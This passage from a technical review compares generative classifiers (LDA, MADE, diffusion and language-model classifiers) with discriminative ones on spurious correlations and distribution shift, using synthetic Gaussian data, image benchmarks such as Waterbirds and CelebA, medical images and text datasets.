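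The two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy. LDA was about as accurate on the minority group as on the majority group, while logistic regression was much less accurate on the minority group. The learned weights explain the difference. With as few as 16 training examples, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight compared with the core feature. Logistic regression gave the spurious feature substantial weight until there were thousands of examples, and also gave more weight to the noise than LDA did.

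Logistic regression behaves this way because many different boundaries fit the training data perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, training moves towards the max-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training example. Equivalently, this boundary fits every example by a fixed margin with the smallest sum of squared weights. Sagawa and colleagues worked out the consequences when there are many noise features. Each training example then has a nearly unique noise pattern, so the classifier can memorize the example by putting weight on that pattern, with little effect on its other predictions.

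Memorizing examples makes the weights larger, so the max-margin classifier tends to be one that memorizes few of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are in the minority group, and the core feature points to the wrong label 16% of the time. A classifier that uses a nearly noiseless spurious feature has to memorize the 100 minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize about 160. In an extreme version of this setting, with at most one minority example in 2,001, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features. Without noise features, the error can stay below one quarter if training gives each group equal total weight.

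In Li and colleagues' data, the core feature always predicts the label correctly, but a classifier can still get a larger margin by using both the core and spurious features. With B = 1 and a weight vector of fixed length, splitting the weight equally between the two features puts a typical majority example 1.41 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. It also puts a typical minority example on the boundary, but the noise features can move it to the correct side. If the noise features are too small to do this without using much of the weight vector's length, the advantage of using both features disappears.

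### Why LDA's advantage reversed

Li and colleagues then raised the core feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6. With this change, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and on the minority group. Li and colleagues suggest that a generative classifier gives most weight to the features that vary least within a class, so it favours the core feature only if that feature varies little.

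LDA's formula gives the size of this effect. With unlimited data, the core feature contributes 2/σ² to the log-odds of a typical example, where σ is the feature's standard deviation within a class. This is 88.9 for σ = 0.15 and 5.6 for σ = 0.6. The spurious feature has a within-class mean of 0.8B and standard deviation of 0.6B. LDA treats it as Gaussian, so it contributes 2 × 0.8 / 0.36, or 4.4. This is twice the correct value for a feature that matches the label 90% of the time, which is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.2. Logistic regression learns the correct value with enough data. The following accuracies come from the same calculation.

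| Core standard deviation | Method | Majority group | Minority group | In-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Either | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.6 | LDA | 99.9% | 63% | 96.2% |
| 0.6 | Logistic regression | 99.0% | 84% | 97.5% |

When the core feature is very consistent, the overcounting makes no difference. At 0.6, it lowers LDA's accuracy on the minority group by 21 points. The calculation also shows that LDA's advantage at 0.15 depends on the sample size. The two methods would tie with unlimited data, and logistic regression does worse only when the training set is small enough for it to memorize.

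### The phase diagrams

To test how general the result was, Li and colleagues varied the size B of the spurious feature and the variance of the noise features, using 32 training examples and 1,024 dimensions. They drew one diagram for each of several standard deviations of the core feature and coloured each point to show which method did better. They call these generalization phase diagrams, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

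| Setting | Better in-distribution | Better out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| High noise variance | LDA | LDA |
| Low noise variance | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Moderate noise and a strong enough spurious feature | Logistic regression | LDA |
| A few rare settings | LDA | Logistic regression |

Larger noise features hurt logistic regression because they let it memorize the training data with smaller weights. A larger B also hurts it, because doubling a feature's size halves the weight needed for the same effect. LDA divides by each feature's variance, so with enough data B has no effect on its predictions. As the core feature became less reliable from one diagram to the next, LDA used the spurious and noise features more. Li and colleagues conclude that neither kind of classifier is better everywhere, even in this simple setting.

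With 32 examples and 1,024 dimensions, LDA's estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so software has to use a substitute, such as one that ignores directions in which the training examples don't vary within a class. The exact borders between regions could depend on the choice of substitute as well as on the generative objective.

### MADE against a multilayer perceptron

Kasa and colleagues object to the choice of LDA. It has a closed-form solution under Gaussian assumptions, which they say gives it an advantage on Gaussian data. Logistic regression is fitted iteratively and can end up with a poor boundary when there are few examples and many dimensions. In their view, the comparison therefore mixes the effects of the training objective and the estimation procedure.

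This objection is partly right. LDA assumes a shared covariance, which is true of these data, and logistic regression doesn't use that assumption. But LDA also assumes that features are Gaussian within each class, and the spurious feature isn't, which puts LDA at a disadvantage. Logistic regression converges to the max-margin boundary if training runs long enough, so its reliance on the spurious feature isn't an optimization failure.

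Kasa and colleagues instead trained two neural networks with the same gradient-based procedure. The discriminative network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard network of fully connected layers, and had 17,410 parameters. The generative network was a version of MADE and had 18,440.

Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015), in *MADE*, started from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. An ordinary autoencoder can simply copy each feature, so its outputs are not valid probabilities. MADE prevents copying by predicting each feature only from the features before it. For three features, the product rule of probability gives

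p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁, x₂)

Masks enforce this order by setting some of the network's weights to zero. With D features, each hidden unit gets a number between 1 and D − 1. A unit numbered 2 receives only the first two features and feeds only the outputs for the third feature onwards. No path then leads from a feature to its own prediction or to that of an earlier feature, and a single pass through the network gives all the factors.

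In Kasa and colleagues' version, the network takes the label as an extra input and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature. Like Li and colleagues' text models, it runs once per class to classify an input.

Their main setting had only two noise features. The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. MADE learned a curved one that favoured the majority group, and it failed completely once the spurious feature was gone. They then varied the conditions:

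- As the number of noise features rose from 2 towards 64, MADE fell almost to chance, while the MLP lost little accuracy.
- The MLP had higher overall and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large training sets, and more data did not fully correct MADE's reliance on the spurious feature.
- When the core feature became less noisy relative to the spurious one, the MLP improved and MADE hardly changed.

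They repeated the comparison with two transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, treating each feature as a token. The discriminative transformer could attend to all features at once, while the generative one predicted each feature from the label and the earlier features. The discriminative transformer again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

A generative classifier has to model the whole input. From this, Li and colleagues infer that it must learn the core feature as well as the spurious one, while Kasa and colleagues infer that it must learn the spurious feature, which a discriminative classifier can ignore.

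### How far the two results agree

Differences in the settings explain some of the disagreement. With two noise features, a discriminative model has little to memorize with, and logistic regression does better in Li and colleagues' diagrams when noise is low. Kasa and colleagues' core feature may also be weak. Its mean is 0.75 in their plots of decision boundaries. If the feature's standard deviation is 1, the classes are 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.3 in the setting where LDA already did worse.

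The results on noise are harder to reconcile, since more noise favours LDA in one study and makes MADE perform very poorly in the other. The two studies varied the noise differently. Li and colleagues raised the variance of about a thousand noise features with 32 training examples, which makes it easier for logistic regression to memorize the examples. Kasa and colleagues added up to 64 noise features and ended training once accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, which limits how much the MLP can memorize.

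This explains why the MLP's performance held up, but not why MADE's collapsed. Neither team ran LDA and MADE on the same data, so the rest of the explanation is based on analysis. The features in this design are independent within each class, so the best MADE can do with Gaussian outputs is learn each feature's mean and variance in each class. Because the variances are the same in both classes, LDA would learn the same thing with unlimited data. MADE's greater flexibility therefore doesn't help here, and with perfect training the two models would make the same predictions.

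That shared limit explains some of Kasa and colleagues' results. A single Gaussian also describes the spurious feature poorly in their data, so even a perfectly trained MADE would give it too much weight, while an MLP can learn its true value. But the limit doesn't explain MADE's complete failure without the spurious feature, because the core feature alone gives 77% accuracy when its mean is 0.75 and its standard deviation is 1. It also doesn't explain why MADE's accuracy stayed the same when the core feature was less noisy. These results suggest that MADE was far from the best fit to the data.

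Sampling error is one possible reason. LDA uses the same covariance for both classes, so an error in the estimated spread of a noise feature affects both equally. MADE can learn a different spread for each class. If its estimates for the two classes differ by 5% on each of 64 noise features, the log-odds have a random error of about 0.5, compared with a contribution of about 1.1 from a core feature with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 1. MADE also has to learn that the last noise feature depends on none of the 65 features before it. Errors like these would reduce accuracy, but they would have to be much larger to bring it close to chance.

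Early stopping could add to the problem. Kasa and colleagues stopped both models after 50 rounds without improvement in validation accuracy. This suits an MLP, but a density model's accuracy can stall while its fit to the data is still improving.

Another possible reason is the masking. In Germain and colleagues' design, no hidden unit connects to the first output, because no feature precedes the first. If a version with labels keeps this rule, its distribution for the first feature can't depend on the class. Kasa and colleagues list the core feature first, so under that rule their MADE could have made almost no use of it to predict the class. This would explain both why the model failed without the spurious feature and why noise in the core feature did not affect its performance. This is a conjecture about the implementation, which reordering the features would test. It would not explain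 the similar result for the transformers, which receive the label before predicting the first feature.

Kasa and colleagues argue that network size cannot explain their result, because the MLP also outperformed MADE in settings where MADE had many more parameters. With 64 noise features, MADE had 42,372 parameters and the MLP had 25,346. But these counts include the weights that the masks set to zero. If the numbers assigned to the hidden units are spread evenly, only about 21,600 of MADE's parameters have any effect. In the main setting, about 12,200 of 18,440 do. That is still far more than four features require, so capacity is an unlikely cause, but the two networks in that setting were less closely matched in size than the totals suggest.

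Kasa and colleagues' results, like Li and colleagues' reversal at 0.6, show that training a model of p(x|y) does not by itself protect against shortcuts. Kasa and colleagues' evidence that noise harms generative classifiers in general is weaker, because the harm may depend on how well these particular models were fitted. One could check this directly on synthetic data, where the true p(x|y) is known, by measuring how far MADE is from it.

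### When the training examples are easy

Both studies change only the spurious feature between training and testing. The core feature stays equally informative, so neither study tests a move from easy examples to hard ones. The monitor from the earlier sections can illustrate what further effects such a move might have.

Suppose the monitor uses the answer's length as well as the original score. Length agrees with correctness 90% of the time, and within each class it is independent of the score. As before, staff train the monitor on answers for which the score alone makes one label at least 95% likely, and the company uses it on the rest. The table shows the accuracy on hard answers whose length points to the wrong label, assuming unlimited training data.

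| Training data | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0% | 21% |
| Easy answers only | 48% | 21% |

As before, selecting easy answers makes the score look more consistent than it is and raises LDA's weight on it from 2 to 7. LDA's weight on length stays the same, so LDA relies less on length relative to the score. Logistic regression correctly learns how informative each feature was in training, so it relies on length whenever the score is close to zero. If length remains 90% reliable on hard answers, logistic regression is slightly more accurate overall (91% versus 89%).

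LDA's advantage in this example is fragile. If length agrees with correctness in 95% of the easy answers, LDA gets only 7% of these hard answers right, and logistic regression gets none. Selecting easy examples helps a generative classifier when the selection makes the core feature more consistent but leaves the spurious feature unchanged. A real selection could easily make both features more consistent.

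### From Gaussian features to images and text

Researchers can use synthetic data to show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions it needs. They can also remove a feature from synthetic data more cleanly than they could remove gender from a photograph. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, replaced the spurious feature with noise and found that larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group. This confirmed that the spurious feature had caused the larger models' poor results.

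Sagawa and colleagues also name two ways their data are simpler than real data. First, their groups differ only in the label and the spurious feature, whereas a real minority group might also have more labelling errors. Second, the variances alone determine how hard each feature is to use in their data. In a photograph, recognising a bird may require a far more complex function of the pixels than recognising water, and a network may tend to learn the simpler function regardless of variance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a theoretical study, notes that it is still unclear what makes features of natural data easy or hard to learn.

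Results also depend on how the shift is constructed. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) analyses another Gaussian problem, in which deployment changes the class means and the spread of the inputs but no feature is marked as spurious. With many dimensions, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies of linear classifiers fall almost on a single line after a standard rescaling. In simulations, classifiers trained with different loss functions and penalties, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests all stayed on that line, so changing the training method gave no effective robustness. LDA and logistic regression both produce linear classifiers, so the gap that Li and colleagues found might well not appear under such a shift.

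Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what B or the noise variance would be for a real image or text dataset. They assigned their five benchmarks to regions of the phase diagram after seeing which classifier did better on each. The diagrams are thus a possible explanation for those results, but can't yet be used to predict which classifier will do better on a new dataset.

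## Benchmark studies on images

With real photographs, researchers cannot set the strength of a spurious feature, and a generative classifier needs a far more capable model of p(x|y) than LDA provides. Li and colleagues compared classifiers based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, with standard image classifiers on four benchmarks. The diffusion classifiers did better under shift on all four. Other teams have tested diffusion classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on medical images, with less uniform results.

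### How a diffusion model classifies an image

To train a diffusion model, software mixes an image x with random noise ε to produce a noisy version:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number t sets the noise level. ᾱ_t is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for example, the image is multiplied by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. The network receives x_t, t and the image's label y, and learns to predict ε. Once it can do this, classifying a new image takes four steps:

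1. Draw a noise level and some random noise, and add the noise to the image.
2. Run the network on the noisy image once for each possible label, and record how far each prediction is from the true noise.
3. Repeat with fresh draws and average the squared errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

As a formula, up to a constant that is the same for every label,

log p(x|y) ≈ −E[‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²]

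where ε_θ is the network's prediction and E is the average over draws of ε and t. Li and colleagues print this without the minus sign, but they do choose the label with the lowest error.

The method works because predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean image. If the noise hides the colour of a person's hair, a network that receives the label "blond" will fill in lighter hair. Its prediction of the noise will be more accurate if the person is blond.

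The formula is only an approximation. With the right weight on each noise level, the average error gives a lower bound on log p(x|y), but diffusion models are usually trained with other weights. The resulting score can rank labels, but one can't simply add log p(y) to it, as Bayes' rule requires when some classes are more common than others. Choosing the label with the lowest error treats all classes as equally common.

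The score also needs many draws. Suppose four draws give errors of 0.21, 0.52, 0.10 and 0.37 for "blond", and 0.22, 0.55, 0.11 and 0.38 for "not blond". The averages are 0.300 and 0.315, so the prediction is "blond". The errors vary far more from draw to draw than between labels, so Li and colleagues use the same noise for every label. With separate draws for each label, the random variation would be much larger than the difference of 0.015.

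### What it costs

Li and colleagues used 100 draws per image on the three two-class benchmarks. Each draw takes one pass through the network per class, so each image took 200 passes, compared with one for a discriminative classifier. On FMoW, which has 62 classes, they made 100 draws for every class, kept the five best classes, and made 400 more draws for each of those, for a total of about 8,200 passes per image.

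They reduced the computation needed for each pass by running the diffusion model on compressed images. An encoder turns a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, a 48-fold reduction. Training then takes about three days on one graphics card. Even so, they say that using these classifiers currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) proposes a different kind of generative model to reduce computation. A visual autoregressive (VAR) model represents an image as a series of tokens and predicts each group of tokens from the earlier ones, much as a language model does with words. In principle, one pass per class gives all the probabilities that make up p(x|y), so FMoW would require 62 passes instead of 8,200.

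The same study tested MeanFlow, a relative of diffusion models that generates images more efficiently. MeanFlow had larger prediction errors than an ordinary diffusion model, and its speed did not make it better at classification.

### ImageNet results and the role of pretraining

Researchers began using large diffusion models as classifiers in 2023. Some used text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which learn from huge collections of captioned images. A caption such as "a photo of a dog" replaces the label, so these models need no further training. A team including Li and Pathak classified images this way in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023). *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method did better than one version of CLIP, a widely used discriminative model that matches images to captions.

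Clark and Jaini (2023) and Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) also used large pretrained models. According to Li and colleagues, these studies found that the models relied more on shape and were more resistant to artificial image corruptions. Li and colleagues point out that generative classification may not be the cause, because the models had seen much more data than an ordinary classifier, and training a network to remove noise may be enough to make it handle corrupted images well.

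In 2023, Li's team also tested diffusion models trained only on ImageNet, with its class labels, and found them competitive with discriminative classifiers. The diffusion models showed effective robustness on the ImageNet-A test set.

ImageNet-A is closer to a test of hard examples than most shift benchmarks because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, misclassified. This selection complicates the comparison, since a model that makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50 will tend to do better on these photographs even if it makes just as many mistakes on other hard images.

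The VAR study compared generative and discriminative classifiers on ImageNet-A and four other shifted versions of ImageNet, which include drawings and objects in unusual settings. On ImageNet-Sketch, a diffusion classifier did much better than all but one of the discriminative models. The VAR classifier had no noticeable advantage on some of the other sets. The benefit of a generative classifier thus seems to depend on both the shift and the type of generative model.

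### Four benchmarks with models trained from scratch

Li and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on each benchmark to remove the effect of extra data. CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW are the collections of celebrity photographs, tissue images and satellite images described earlier. In Waterbirds, the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the spurious feature because most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land.

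The discriminative models were ResNets, a standard family of image networks. Li and colleagues trained them both in the ordinary way and with methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Just Train Twice trains one network, finds the examples it fits badly, and gives them more weight when training a second. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and uses it to choose which examples to emphasize when training the main one. Class rebalancing samples every class equally often.

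The table gives accuracies in percent. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy on the worst region in later years for FMoW.

| Benchmark | Standard training, ID | Standard training, shifted | Best other discriminative method, shifted | Generative, ID | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 (Just Train Twice) | 96.8 | 79.4 |
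| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 (class rebalancing) | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 (class rebalancing) | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 (Just Train Twice) | 62.8 | 35.8 |

Under shift, the generative classifier scores between 8 and 47 points higher than standard training. It beats the best discriminative method by 46.5 points on Waterbirds, 12.5 on Camelyon17, 4.0 on FMoW and 0.5 on CelebA. The CelebA result is effectively a tie, because the standard test set contains only 180 photographs of blond men, and if they are the worst group, half a point is about one photograph. Class rebalancing also takes much less compute on CelebA and has higher in-distribution accuracy, at 94.1%.

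The methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts often did worse than standard training. On images from the new hospital in Camelyon17, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both scored about 66%, compared with 78.3% for standard training. On CelebA, both had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training.

Li and colleagues also plotted shifted accuracy against ID accuracy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier lies further up the same trend line as the discriminative models, so it has no effective robustness there. On CelebA, it lies above the line because it matches the worst-group accuracy of class rebalancing with lower ID accuracy. Camelyon17 may show the same pattern as CelebA, but its results vary a lot from run to run.

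So the largest gain in the table, on Waterbirds, is not evidence that generative classifiers respond differently to a shift. They may instead learn more from a small training set, as Ng and Jordan's theory predicts for naive Bayes. The trend line suggests that most of the advantage would disappear if a discriminative model matched their ID accuracy.

Li and colleagues also found that generative classifiers had greater effective robustness on two other benchmarks, Living-17 and Entity-30, with a much stronger effect on Entity-30. Each class in these benchmarks is a broad category, such as a type of animal, and the test images show subgroups absent from the training images. They took the discriminative results from an earlier study, which had also tried stronger data augmentation and training on deliberately perturbed images.

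One weakness of the trend-line evidence is that the points for the diffusion models are checkpoints saved during a single training run with default settings, while each point for the discriminative models in the main plots is a separate run. The checkpoints show how the two accuracies rise together during training, but not how much the result would vary between runs.

### How fair the comparison is

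The diffusion model's network has 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million. To test whether size explains the gap, Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, deeper versions of the same network. For each of the three sizes, they tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, accuracy improved from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 but no further.

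They conclude that size is not responsible. The evidence makes this likely, but they tested only up to a ResNet-152, which has about 60 million parameters, far fewer than the diffusion model. Two other results support their conclusion. On Camelyon17, a smaller diffusion model did much better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. In their text experiments, both classifiers had the same architecture and size, and the generative one still had higher worst-group accuracy.

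Training from scratch excludes extra data, but it also makes the discriminative models weaker than those used in practice, which normally start from a network trained on ImageNet. Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images, too few for a ResNet to learn much about birds. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million extra labelled images, but only on CelebA. Pretraining improved the model, but not enough to match the generative classifier's effective robustness. They did not report the same check for Waterbirds, where the gap is largest and knowledge of what birds look like would presumably help most.

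The generative classifier also used a pretrained component, an encoder that compresses the images and was trained on other data. To measure the encoder's effect, Li and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, a simple linear method, fitted only to each benchmark's own images. This method reduces each patch of 8 × 8 pixels to four numbers.

Without the pretrained encoder, the generative classifier did better on two of the three datasets. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, for example, its accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect across datasets. But on Waterbirds, the encoder accounts for more than a third of the 47-point advantage over standard training, which leaves a still large advantage of about 29 points.

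Another difference between the two methods is that a diffusion model is trained on every image at many noise levels, while the ResNets were trained only on clean images with random crops and flips. Training on noisy images may itself make a network rely less on fine detail, such as the texture left by a hospital's staining process. Li and colleagues suggest this may explain the earlier results on corrupted images, and it could also apply to their own image results. Training a discriminative network on the same noisy images would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of using a generative classifier.

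For every method, settings and stopping points were chosen using only ID data. This seems fair, since someone who doesn't know what shift to expect would have to do the same. It puts Just Train Twice and similar methods at a disadvantage, because their developers often tune them with knowledge of the groups. ID data worked well as a guide for the diffusion model. When the model began to overfit on Waterbirds, its error on held-out images rose at the same time as its accuracy fell.

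*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) trained one density model per class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image that an attacker computes to cause a mistake. Under attack, the generative classifier was 72.3% accurate, compared with 70.2% for a discriminative one, but it was less accurate on clean images (88.1% versus 90.8%). Li and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that this kind of robustness doesn't carry over to natural distribution shifts, so generative classifiers built for this purpose should not be counted as evidence here.

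### Medical images

Domain shifts are common in medical imaging because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and procedures. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025) presents CytoDiffusion, a diffusion classifier that identifies types of blood cell from microscope images. Under domain shift, its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 73.8% for discriminative models.

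The gap was much smaller without a shift. On the team's own dataset, CytoDiffusion was 89.4% accurate, compared with 87.9% for EfficientNetV2-M, the better of the two discriminative networks they trained. CytoDiffusion led by about 0.2 points on two public datasets, but EfficientNetV2-M did better on a third, with 98.7% versus 96.5%. Because CytoDiffusion's advantage grew from about a point to more than 11 under shift, it looks more like effective robustness than the Waterbirds result does. CytoDiffusion also did better when training data were scarce, with a balanced accuracy of 96.2% versus 92.4%.

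This study also provides evidence about hard examples, because the experts who labelled the team's images recorded how confident they were. Deltadahl and colleagues sorted 1,000 test images by CytoDiffusion's confidence and measured an individual expert's accuracy at each level, using the experts' consensus as the correct answer. For the expert whose results they present in detail, the model's confidence predicted that expert's accuracy better than the experts' own average confidence did. At high confidence levels, a discriminative transformer's accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence. The diffusion model's confidence therefore indicated which cells were hard to classify, at least on test images from its own domain. The result does not show how the model would have performed if trained only on easy cells.

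Deltadahl and colleagues also argue that CytoDiffusion has not learned shortcuts because experts could barely distinguish its generated blood cell images from real ones. Ten haematologists who tried were right 52.3% of the time, little better than guessing. This suggests that the model has learned what blood cells look like in the training data. But a perfect model of those images would also reproduce any spurious features in them. If most training images of one cell type came from a laboratory with darker staining, the generated images of that type would be darker too, and a classifier using Bayes' rule would count darkness as evidence for that type.

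Poor images would not show that the classifier is bad either. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model on CelebA could reach 90% accuracy, averaged over the classes, while its generated faces still had obvious flaws. They also give a simple proof that image quality and accuracy can come apart. Take any generative classifier and replace p(x|y) with

λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

where q(x) is a distribution of meaningless images and λ is a small positive number. The second term is the same for every class, so with equally common classes the predicted labels don't change, yet almost every image the new model generates is meaningless.

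Generated images can still help with auditing. Li and colleagues generated faces from the same starting noise at several points in training and saw a "blond" image change to show a man. The model was assigning more probability to blond men, so its learned association between hair colour and gender had weakened.

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) tested diffusion classifiers on chest X-rays and photographs of possible skin cancers. Both pretrained diffusion models and ones trained from scratch were competitive with leading discriminative classifiers. These results extend the evidence on ordinary accuracy to other types of medical image, but they do not measure accuracy under shift.

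### Backgrounds and large objects

Fathi and colleagues found that a diffusion classifier can depend more on the background than a discriminative model does. They compared Stable Diffusion 2, without further training, with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2. Their test images came from 20 ImageNet classes and had the original background, an altered one or none. The table gives accuracies in percent.

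| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Generated from the name of the class | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Generated from a caption of the image | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Conflicting colours lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 points and conflicting textures lowered it by 19, compared with 6 and 7 for OpenCLIP. A background made to suit the class raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy by more than 5 points, which also suggests that it uses the background as evidence.

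The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled by large objects than OpenCLIP was. In another test, each classifier had to choose between a correct caption for a picture of several objects and a caption with one object changed. The diffusion classifier was right 95% of the time when the largest object was changed, but only 59% of the time, not far above chance, when a smaller one was. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77%.

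The diffusion classifier linked attributes to the right objects more often than OpenCLIP in five of the seven categories tested. When shown a picture of two fruits of different colours, it gave one fruit the other's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. A smaller set of experiments with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed the same overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

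Fathi and colleagues attribute the classifier's reliance on backgrounds and large objects to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole image. They show that most of the error falls on the background at every noise level. This alone doesn't prove their explanation, because background error that is the same under every label, however large, cancels out when the classifier compares labels.

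The weighting of noise levels could contribute. Heavy noise hides small details but leaves large areas of colour visible. Fathi and colleagues weighted all noise levels equally, which gives heavy noise more weight than an exact calculation of p(x|y) would. Large features, including backgrounds, may therefore have too much influence on the score.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because a similar scoring rule did well on Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature. The two studies also used very different discriminative models. Li and colleagues' ResNets were trained on a few thousand pictures in which the background nearly always matched the bird, while OpenCLIP was trained on a very large collection of captioned images, in which the same object appears in many settings. A diffusion classifier may therefore rely on the background less than a ResNet trained on a small,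 biased dataset, but more than a discriminative model with broad pretraining.

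## Benchmark studies on text

The image experiments compared diffusion models with ResNets, so the two classifiers differed in much more than their training objective. With text, one network can serve as either kind of classifier, which should make the comparison cleaner. But two teams that made this comparison on the same collection of online comments got opposite results.

### Three ways to train a language model as a classifier

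The text models of Li and colleagues, described earlier, have one special token per class. Depending on where that token goes and which predictions count in training, there are three set-ups:

- In the generative set-up, the label comes before the text, and the model scores the text under each label.
- In the set-up that Kasa and colleagues call pseudo-generative, the label comes after the text, and the predictions of the words and the label all count.
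- In the discriminative set-up, the label also comes last, but only its prediction counts.

On paper, the generative and pseudo-generative set-ups have the same goal, because the joint log-probability splits in two ways:

log p(x, y) = log p(y) + log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

A perfect model would give the same classification whether it was generative or pseudo-generative. Real models differ because they learn different factors of the joint probability p(x, y). A pseudo-generative model learns p(y|x) directly, but for a comment of 100 tokens the label is only one of 101 predictions. In a generative model the label can affect the prediction of every token, but the classification depends on a small difference between two large sums of log losses.

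For example, suppose a toxicity classifier assigns a comment a log-probability of −298.0 after the "toxic" token and −299.5 after the "not toxic" token. The difference of 1.5 means the text is about 4.5 times as probable under "toxic". If both labels are equally common, the comment has an 82% chance of being toxic. If only 11.4% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule lowers this to 37%, and the predicted label changes to "not toxic". The results below depend heavily on whether the software includes p(y).

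### Small training sets

*Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* (2015) used a recurrent network's text probabilities to infer labels. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues systematically compared generative and discriminative classifiers on six datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia articles and questions. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time.

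When trained on all the data, the discriminative LSTM outperformed the generative LSTM on every dataset. On news topics, it scored 92.1%, compared with 90.7% for the better of two generative versions. With between 5 and 1,000 training examples per class, the generative LSTM did better in almost all cases on five of the six datasets. Ng and Jordan predicted this pattern for naive Bayes, which, unlike an LSTM, treats words as independent.

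Yogatama and colleagues also tested what they called shifts in the data distribution. In one test, the models were trained on one class at a time, without access to earlier examples. The discriminative LSTM learned to predict whichever class it was trained on last, and its accuracy on a ten-class dataset fell to 10.0%. The generative versions scored 68.5% and 70.5%, close to their results with ordinary training. In another test, one class had no labelled examples, only a word vector for its name. The discriminative model never predicted that class. The generative model correctly identified about 1% of that class's examples, and did much better on many of the classes tested this way after training on its own predictions.

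These results concern new classes. They don't show how either model handles harder examples of familiar classes, or a spurious feature that stops working.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers trained from scratch. They used nine datasets, training sets of at least 128 examples, three model sizes and three random seeds. The generative model's advantage on small training sets depended on model size. With one layer, every method was close to chance on little data, and only the discriminative model improved much with more. With twelve layers, the generative model did better on little data but lost its lead as data increased. On full datasets, the best twelve-layer model was a pseudo-generative one trained to fill in hidden words.

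Kasa, Gupta and colleagues also corrupted the test texts by deleting random words or replacing them with others. The twelve-layer discriminative model's score fell by a tenth when 51% of the words were deleted, compared with 38% for the generative model. When words were replaced, the figures were 32% and 29%. Random corruption is not much like a change of topic or difficulty, and they warn that their findings may not hold under distribution shift.

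### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, built GenNLI, which scores the hypothesis given the premise and each possible label. After generative training, they tuned it to favour the correct label over the others.

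With 100 training examples per class, GenNLI, a generative classifier for natural language inference, beat three large pretrained discriminative models on four of five datasets. On SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, it scored 50.6%, compared with 49.3% for RoBERTa, the best of the three. With 1,000 examples per class, RoBERTa scored 82.8% and GenNLI scored 64.2%.

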